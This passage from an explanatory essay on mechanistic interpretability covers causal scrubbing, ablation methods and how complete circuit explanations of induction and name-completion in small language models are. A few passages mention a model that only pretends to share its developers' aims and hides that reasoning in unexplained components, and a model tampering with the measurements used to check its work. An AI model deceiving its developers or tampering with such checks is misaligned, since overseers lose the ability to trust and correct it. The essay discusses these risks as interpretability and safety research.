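- Ablating at every token position gave lower scores than ablating at the positions the circuit specifies.

The version that best matched the original hypothesis, with individual connections and specific positions, had a median score well over 100%. Across sentences, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and some outliers reached tens of thousands of percent.

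The order of averaging also affected the score. In a made-up example, the full model prefers the correct name by 4 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, while the circuit prefers it by 3 and 0.3. Dividing the circuit's average preference by the full model's gives $1.65 / 2.05 \approx 80\%$. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 300%, which average 188%. Redwood averages the losses before calculating a percentage, so a few examples with tiny differences cannot dominate its scores in this way.

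Miller and colleagues also studied tiny transformers compiled from known programs instead of trained. One program calculates what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. It needs a certain connection only for information about token positions. Setting the connection to zero destroys this information, but resampling preserves it because a given position has the same representation in every input. The connection is therefore part of the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling. After Miller and colleagues matched the definition of the correct circuit to the ablation method, three automatic search algorithms recovered it perfectly.

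They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task a circuit has to perform. They did not test causal scrubbing because separating every path often takes too much compute, but their conclusion still applies to the induction scores. Redwood's swaps leave information about positions in place, so the scores don't test how the model handles positions. A test that also removed this information would evaluate a different explanation.

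Sometimes two experiments that appear to use the same ablation do not. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, compared two ways of setting one attention head to zero in the smallest GPT-2. The model joins the outputs of all the heads in a layer, $z_1$ to $z_{12}$, and multiplies them by an output matrix:

$$\text{output} = \sum_{h=1}^{12} W_O^h\, z_h$$

To remove head 3, an experimenter has to set $z_3$ to zero before this multiplication. The faulty method instead sets a twelfth of the finished output vector to zero. That slice contains contributions from all twelve heads, so the method removes a little of every head and leaves most of head 3 in place. Huang found this error in existing code.

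Each test sequence listed four random words and then repeated the first three, and the model had to predict the fourth. Huang measured how much each of the 144 ablations lowered the log probability of the correct word. The two methods' results had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the correlation was 0.001, and again the lists did not overlap.

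With the corrected ablation, removing one of the top five heads raised the loss on new examples by 0.412 nats on average, compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads. But three of the five are in the first layer, where no head can perform induction by the standard mechanism. The corrected ablation therefore identifies heads that the task depends on, which are not necessarily the heads that perform it.

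Huang also found no reliable evidence that the five heads in GPT-2 matter more for copying than for arithmetic. The evidence was suggestive in the main experiment ($p = 0.078$) and weaker in a larger one ($p = 0.274$). All these results come from zero ablation, so they do not show how the ranking would change with resampling. Nothing suggests that Redwood made the implementation error, since its graph gives each head its own output matrix.

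Even a correctly done ablation can understate a head's importance in larger models. *The Hydra Effect*, a 2023 paper on language models, reports that when researchers ablate one layer of attention heads, a later layer appears to take over its function. This kind of compensation cannot affect Redwood's induction scores, because heads 1.5 and 1.6 are in the model's last layer and no later head can respond to the swaps.

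## How complete circuit explanations are

The textbook hypothesis describes a real mechanism, since keys that carry only the previous token remain mostly effective. But the circuit leaves out most of what makes the two induction heads useful. An explanation can be accurate in everything it includes but still incomplete, so circuit researchers judge accuracy and completeness by separate criteria.

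### Three criteria for a circuit

The usual definitions come from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied the name-completion circuit that Miller and colleagues later re-examined, with which the smallest GPT-2 picks the name a sentence has mentioned only once. Their measure of performance, $F$, is the average logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. It is 3.56 for the whole model $M$. To find $F$ for a circuit $C$, they set every head outside the circuit to its average activation on similar sentences with three unrelated names. The criteria are:

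- **Faithfulness:** the circuit performs about as well as the model, so $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
- **Completeness:** the circuit and the model remain alike under damage. For every set $K$ of components in the circuit, removing $K$ from both leaves $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ small.
- **Minimality:** every component $v$ in the circuit does some work. For each $v$ there is a set $K$ for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large.

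Faithfulness in this sense concerns only performance. Redwood uses the word to mean something stronger, that the explanation matches what the model computes.

Wang and colleagues explain the need for the second criterion with a model that contains two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and outputs "yes" if either does. $C_1$ alone performs perfectly, so it is faithful. But an explanation that includes only $C_1$ is incomplete, because removing $C_1$ from both the explanation and the model leaves the explanation empty, while the model still does the task through $C_2$.

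Resampling can expose the same omission in one step. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" on half of the inputs, and the experimenter runs $C_2$ on a different input chosen at random. $C_1$ still outputs "yes" whenever that is correct, but when the answer is "no", $C_2$ wrongly outputs "yes" half of the time, so a quarter of all answers are wrong. Switching $C_2$ off instead would have left every answer correct. A causal scrubbing score can therefore reveal that an explanation is incomplete, even though it only compares performance.

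A circuit can also be necessary without being complete. An induction head may need the record of "urs" to find "ley", yet achieve only part of its usual performance with that record alone. Redwood's refinements suggest that the induction heads it studied work somewhat like this.

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found has 26 heads and retains 87% of the model's logit difference. Every head passed the minimality test, though some changed the logit difference by only about 1%. Completeness was harder to check, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Removing random subsets, or whole classes of heads with the same function, affected the circuit and the model about equally. However, a search that chose heads to remove one at a time, to make the circuit and the model differ as much as possible, found sets whose removal left their logit differences 3.09 apart. This gap is 87% of the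 model's original logit difference, so the circuit failed this test of completeness.

Three heads copy the correct name to the output, but removing all of them lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Wang and colleagues added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. A simpler circuit without them had been about as faithful, but removing random subsets of heads showed that it was incomplete.

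The 87% also depends on parts of the model that the circuit does not explain. Wang and colleagues tested the circuit's 26 heads with all the MLPs intact, and the model could not do the task when they removed every MLP after the first.

### From one score to a whole field

One can argue from Redwood's 35% to a conclusion about circuit research in general:

1. If an explanation includes everything that matters for a behaviour, resampling everything it leaves out preserves the behaviour.
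2. Resampling everything the textbook hypothesis leaves out preserves only 35% of the induction heads' benefit.
3. The textbook hypothesis is therefore incomplete.
4. Induction is among the best understood behaviours of language models, and Redwood tested it in one of the simplest transformers that can perform it.
5. Explanations of larger models are therefore probably no more complete.

The first premise is the central idea of causal scrubbing as Redwood Research presents it. A researcher who rejects this premise has to name some other observation that would count against an explanation.

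Neel Nanda raised the main objection in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a dialogue with Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood. He argued that every ablation disturbs the model in ways unrelated to the explanation, and that these disturbances might cause some of the lost performance. For example, one head may partly cancel another, or a swap may change the scale that layer norm applies. The Redwood side replied that it saw no reason to blame the ablation when the explanation could simply be wrong.

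Evidence suggests that such side effects can be large. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* examines how later parts of a model compensate when an experimenter ablates a head. Layer norm alone may account for 30% of this compensation for the head's direct effect. Removing a vector from the residual stream changes the stream's length, so the normalisation rescales everything that remains. Resampling should cause less rescaling because it replaces the removed vector with one of typical size.

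Redwood's refinements help separate the two explanations. Refinements 1 and 4 recovered 37 of the 65 points missing from the textbook score by correcting only how, and how strongly, the same tokens reach the induction heads. Refinement 2 recovered another 14 points by including more tokens, and the last 14 remain unexplained. These shares depend on the order in which the refinements were applied.

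The third step therefore holds, because the textbook hypothesis claims that information travels only by certain routes, and that claim is false. How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. The hypothesis was a better account of which tokens guide the head than the 35% figure suggests, but editing the model or predicting what happens when layer 0 changes also requires knowing the routes.

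The score counts everything the two heads contribute, so the second premise covers more than induction. An explanation of induction could be fairly complete and still score badly as an explanation of the two heads. This matters for the fifth step because "researchers do not fully understand these heads" is a weaker premise than "researchers do not understand induction".

### The same test on other explanations

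If other explanations did equally badly on the same kind of test, there would be a stronger case for generalizing from one model to the field. Variengien applied causal scrubbing to the name-completion circuit he had helped to discover. He ran everything outside the circuit on a sentence with the same template but random names. In the first experiment, he let every MLP keep its original input along the paths of the circuit, since the published explanation made no claim about MLPs. The logit difference fell to 1.85, about 50% of the original. In the second, he kept only direct interactions between heads inside the circuit, with specified paths from the embeddings to the heads where the circuit begins. The logit difference fell to 0.83, or 22% of the original.

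These figures vary widely between sentences, with a standard deviation of 2.13 in both experiments. With 100 sentences, the standard error of each average is about 0.2, so sampling error does not explain the drop from 87%. Variengien attributed the drop to two differences between the tests. Resampling names disrupts the model more than averaging activations does, and scrubbing separates paths that the original test left joined. In the original test, for example, a head at the end of the sentence could still read the correct output of an induction head directly, although the circuit includes no such path. He concluded that the explanation was worse than he had thought, but probably still one of the best short descriptions of how the model does the task.

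Nanda's example of a well-explained component was a head in the smallest GPT-2 that performs copy suppression. When the model is about to predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head lowers that token's probability. Restricting the head to this behaviour recovered 77% of its effect on ordinary text. A more specific explanation, which also limited what the head's queries could contain, recovered 30–40%.

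| Explanation | Score | Meaning of 0% | Meaning of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook induction, two heads | 35% | both heads resampled | intact model |
| Induction, refinement 4 | 86% | both heads resampled | intact model |
| Name completion, averaged activations | 87% | no preference between the names | intact model |
| Name completion, causal scrubbing | 50% and 22% | no preference between the names | intact model |
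| Copy suppression, one head | 77%, or 30–40% if more specific | head replaced by its average output | intact head |
| Parenthesis checker | 72% | answers shuffled between inputs | intact model |

Scores are not comparable across rows with different zero points. Within the name-completion and copy-suppression rows, the score falls sharply when a test checks more specific claims in the explanation, a pattern similar to Redwood's.

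Lawrence Chan used his own implementation of causal scrubbing to check published explanations of small networks trained on modular arithmetic, and reported that they held up quite well. Other researchers used similar tests to confirm their solutions to puzzles about small networks. The method therefore does not always give low scores. But these networks each learned one precisely defined task, so the results provide little evidence about models trained on web text, where several rough strategies can help with the same prediction.

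The fifth step also assumes that a larger model is at least as hard to explain. This may be wrong, because Redwood's model has only sixteen heads for all English web text, so each may have to do several jobs, whereas a larger model has room for specialized heads. The Redwood researchers doubted the related hope that explanations would recover more of the performance of bigger models, and some findings support their doubt. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* describes a second way in which language models copy, by the meaning of whole words instead of token by token, so an explanation of copying in such a model has to cover both. Wang and colleagues found that induction heads in the name-completion circuit output a pointer to an earlier position, a function the standard account does not mention.

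Two heads in one model can't establish how complete circuit explanations are in general. But together with the name-completion and copy-suppression results, they suggest that a circuit may omit much of what the model uses even if it performs well when researchers average out everything else. There is little reason to assume such a circuit is complete until someone has tested it more strictly.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

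The phrase "the induction circuit" implies that there is only one. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using a copying task very close to induction. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to predict D. They divided the vocabulary into four bands by how often each token occurs in the training data, and added a control group that mixed tokens in proportion to their frequency. They ran the ACDC search three times for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia language models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), which gave 75 circuits.

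The circuits for rare tokens were systematically larger, and the circuits for different bands contained different connections. These structural differences do not establish that the model copies rare and common tokens by different mechanisms. Connections found in only one band also improved performance in the others. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The model still copied correctly when the researchers exchanged internal activations between bands. Repeated searches within one band also found different circuits that worked equally well.

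As a control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained six small transformers to copy under one cue and to recall memorised pairs under another. Direct ablations confirmed that these models used different components for the two rules, and the same analysis detected the difference. This makes the negative result for the Pythia models more convincing, though the test could reliably detect only advantages of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points in accuracy, depending on the model. They also did not look for differences between token positions or between features within a component.

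The 99% is measured relative to the extracted circuits' performance, not the model's. It shows that the circuits share nearly everything they need, but it doesn't show how much they all omit.

The scoring method also affects how accurate a circuit appears. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared this with keeping only the connections the search had selected. The looser method raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points because it restored connections the explanation had left out. But Miller and colleagues had found the opposite pattern for the name-completion circuit, which scored higher when they ablated individual connections instead of whole components.

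A faithful circuit may be incomplete if other circuits can perform the same task. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, listed every candidate explanation of a very small network. They found that several circuits reproduced its behaviour with no error, and that a single circuit allowed several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed interchange interventions perfectly, and one algorithm could match several subspaces of the network's activations.

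*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect larger models to contain circuits that share few connections but make the same predictions. The number of possible circuits grows exponentially with the number of connections, so even Redwood's two-layer model, with only 305 connections, has $2^{305}$ possible circuits, or roughly $10^{92}$. Each circuit adds up its contributions to an output vector, and with so many circuits, some that share few connections must produce almost the same vector. The small differences between these vectors don't change the prediction if the model scores the correct answer clearly above the alternatives. The paper proves that such circuits exist, but not that a model uses each of them in its normal operation. Some could match the model's predictions largely by coincidence.

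Evidence from trained models is mixed. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. It finds that alternative circuits are common when a model has low confidence in its answer and less common when confidence is high. In one of its studies, zero ablation and resampling give completely conflicting results for the same neurons. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also finds that circuits change with defensible choices of analysis, but its circuits are not functionally interchangeable. Structural differences between two circuits may therefore matter in some cases and not in others, and only a test of the circuits' function can show whether they do.

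Narrow test data can hide further omissions. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) looks for name-completion circuits in GPT-2 on one version of the task and tests them on others. In one set of tests, the circuits were limited to 5% of the model's connections, and the search method estimated each connection's importance from gradients. On the usual scale, where the intact model scores 1, a circuit found on sentences with two names scored 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. No combination of circuit and task version in this set scored above 0.42, so these circuits recover very little. Larger circuits or a better search method could score considerably higher, so the results apply to small circuits found this way, not to the best available explanation of the task.

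### What a percentage is worth

The 2023 dialogue was largely about how high a score needs to be. The Redwood side claimed that induction heads do not exist, if the term means heads whose behavior is mostly explained by induction. One participant guessed that induction might account for less than 1% of what such heads do, though another expected much more in small attention-only models. The estimate for a head replaced by a program that performs only exact induction was 10–20%. These figures were conversational guesses, based partly on Redwood's earlier results.

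Nanda read the same evidence differently, and thought an explanation that captures an important part of a mechanism can be useful without accounting for the rest. He noted that researchers had found a recognisable pattern across language models, whose workings might have been incomprehensible, and that some heads clearly take part in it while others do not. He never claimed that the heads that take part do nothing else, and he pointed out that the original analysis of the weights had shown only that one term among many performs induction.

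Greenblatt proposed a much stricter standard for large models, about 99% of performance. He wanted to convert percentages into something easier to judge, the weaker model that would have the same loss. If $L_b$ is the loss of a simple baseline, such as predicting from word frequencies alone, and $L_m$ is the loss of the model, an explanation that recovers a share $p$ has the loss

$$L = L_b - p\,(L_b - L_m)$$

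By his rough calculation, which he said he should double-check, an explanation of GPT-4 that recovers less than 98% on web text does no better than GPT-3.5. The unexplained part could then contain everything that makes GPT-4 more capable.

High percentages can be misleading, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the baseline loss is 6, the model's loss is 2, and loss falls in proportion to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is the training compute.

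| Share recovered | Loss | Training computation of a model with the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 2.08 | about 1/2 |
| 90% | 2.40 | about 1/38 |
| 50% | 4.00 | about 1/1,000,000 |

Most of the improvement over the baseline comes from things that even weak models learn, such as common words and basic grammar. The last few points of improvement come from abilities that only the stronger model has.

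Rare behaviour is even harder to detect. Suppose a mechanism matters for one token in 10,000, and losing it raises the loss on that token by 5. The average loss rises by 0.0005, which is about one eightieth of a percentage point in this example. An explanation could recover 99.9% and still omit the mechanism. The Redwood side applied this to deception, arguing that a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims might do the relevant reasoning in components nobody has explained. Nanda agreed that anyone who hopes to prove a model safe by listing all its features would need a score of around 99.9%.

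He did not accept the 99% standard for interpretability in general. He expects models to consist of many simple heuristics that interact in messy ways, so an explanation would have to reproduce a lot of unimportant detail to score that high. He also argued that GPT-4 gets certain crucial things right that GPT-3.5 gets wrong, rather than being slightly better everywhere. If so, researchers could study those cases directly and ignore most of the remaining loss.

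The participants discussed testing this on a set of programming problems where GPT-4 solves 50% and GPT-3.5 solves 20%. An explanation that reached 40% would be impressive because it would recover two thirds of the gap. GPT-3.5 would be the zero point, so the explanation would get no credit for grammar. Greenblatt's side doubted that current methods could achieve this, since solving such problems uses much of the model.

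Others in the discussion questioned whether an explanation has to cover a whole mechanism to be useful. The researcher John Wentworth considered 99% a reasonable everyday standard, but for the more modest goal of finding a small set of variables that almost completely determines some part of the model's behaviour, and so ruling out everything else. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that circuit research already tries to do this. But researchers do not reach 99% even for pieces of behaviour while keeping the circuit small. Redwood's refinement 3 illustrates the trade-off, since it scored higher than refinement 4 but was less specific.

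Restating a loss as a weaker model has limits when the loss comes from resampling. A weaker model makes sensible use of what little it knows, while a scrubbed one can be confidently wrong. Redwood's parenthesis checker is an extreme case. Since 26% of its test sequences were balanced, a constant guess of 26% has a loss of

$$-(0.26 \ln 0.26 + 0.74 \ln 0.74) \approx 0.573$$

Under the hypothesis that scored 72%, the scrubbed model had a loss of 1.22, which is worse than making the same guess for every input. If that constant guess were the zero point, the hypothesis would score −113%. Redwood's researchers acknowledged this and said they should have included the comparison. They still considered the explanation meaningful because they expected the scrubbed model to do much better than the constant guess once its confidence was recalibrated.

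The induction score could change in the same direction. Suppose that deleting both induction heads gave a loss of 0.200 (an invented figure), compared with 0.213 when Redwood resampled them. The textbook hypothesis, at about 0.194, would then recover only 15% of the benefit of having the heads. Another useful reference point would be an equally specific but arbitrary hypothesis, such as one that names a different layer 0 head as the source of the keys.

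### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, changed his interpretation of the results more than once. Around November 2022, when the first scores came in, he considered the explanations "seriously, problematically incomplete". A few months later he wrote that he did not know what the numbers meant. He would have been inclined to call an explanation that scored 95% basically correct. Redwood's scores were low enough to show that its explanations were at best partly correct, and he could not say how useful a partly correct explanation is. He found it plausible that they were good enough for making AI systems safe, but also that they were nearly useless for it.

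He proposed to settle the matter by testing what people can do with an explanation. Developers train language models to predict text but judge them largely by how well they answer questions or write. Similarly, researchers could use the causal scrubbing score to search for explanations, then check whether those explanations help with a practical task, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail.

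Wang and colleagues had already tried such a task. Their circuit relies on detecting which name occurs twice, so they wrote passages in which both names occur twice, such as "John and Mary went to the store. Mary had a good day." followed by John giving someone a bottle of milk. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% in a control version where the extra sentence repeated John's name instead. They had therefore used the circuit to predict a real weakness, even though their explanation later scored 50% or less under causal scrubbing. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, and that they did not fully understand what happens inside the model when it processes them.

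By January 2024 Shlegeris had become more pessimistic. In a review of the work, he still considered the score the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers. He thought its main contribution was negative, because it showed that induction heads are not the simple circuit many people claimed and gave mediocre results for the name-completion circuit. These results helped convince Redwood to stop working on interpretability, and he was glad of that decision. He believed that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size or was likely to.

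Shlegeris also suggested that few researchers had adopted the method because it is tedious to implement and makes explanations look bad, which he thought they were. Chan agreed that low scores had probably discouraged people, but cited the successful uses on small models as evidence that the work had more influence than Shlegeris thought.

If faithful explanations are out of reach, measuring faithfulness matters less. Shlegeris recommended that interpretability researchers compare their techniques on practical problems instead. His examples included weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor has to bring out a stronger model's abilities, and detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements people use to check its work.

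Nanda has moved somewhat in the same direction. In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said he no longer expected interpretability to reverse-engineer models completely and called it one useful tool among many. His team at Google DeepMind later reorganised its work around tasks with measurable results, as Nanda explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He and Shlegeris still differ over how much to expect from partial explanations.

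A practical test is convincing only if it includes other methods for comparison. Greenblatt and Shlegeris's side of the dialogue insisted on this because people might get the same result by questioning the model or training a simple classifier on its activations. In one technique, for example, a person looks at the features a classifier relies on and removes those that are irrelevant to the task. This made the classifier generalise better, although one of the researchers involved did not consider the underlying circuits very informative. A simple method that deletes tokens from the input later performed well on the same task. The researcher took this as a sign that the task had been easier than expected, and became less confident that the technique would work on harder ones.

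*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that "usefulness is not the same as understanding". It gives the example of a system that reads a model's activations and describes them in ordinary language. Such a system might be useful on average, but it could report that the model was reasoning about being evaluated when the activations contain no such reasoning, and a user could not trace the description back to any particular part of the activations.

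A circuit explanation can also make correct predictions without being complete. The passages with two repeated names worked because Wang and colleagues had correctly identified one thing the model relies on, and they would have worked whether or not their account of the rest of the circuit was complete. A more complete explanation can allow further predictions. Someone who knew that Redwood's induction heads compare more than one preceding token could predict when the heads will choose between several earlier occurrences of "urs", which the textbook hypothesis does not predict.
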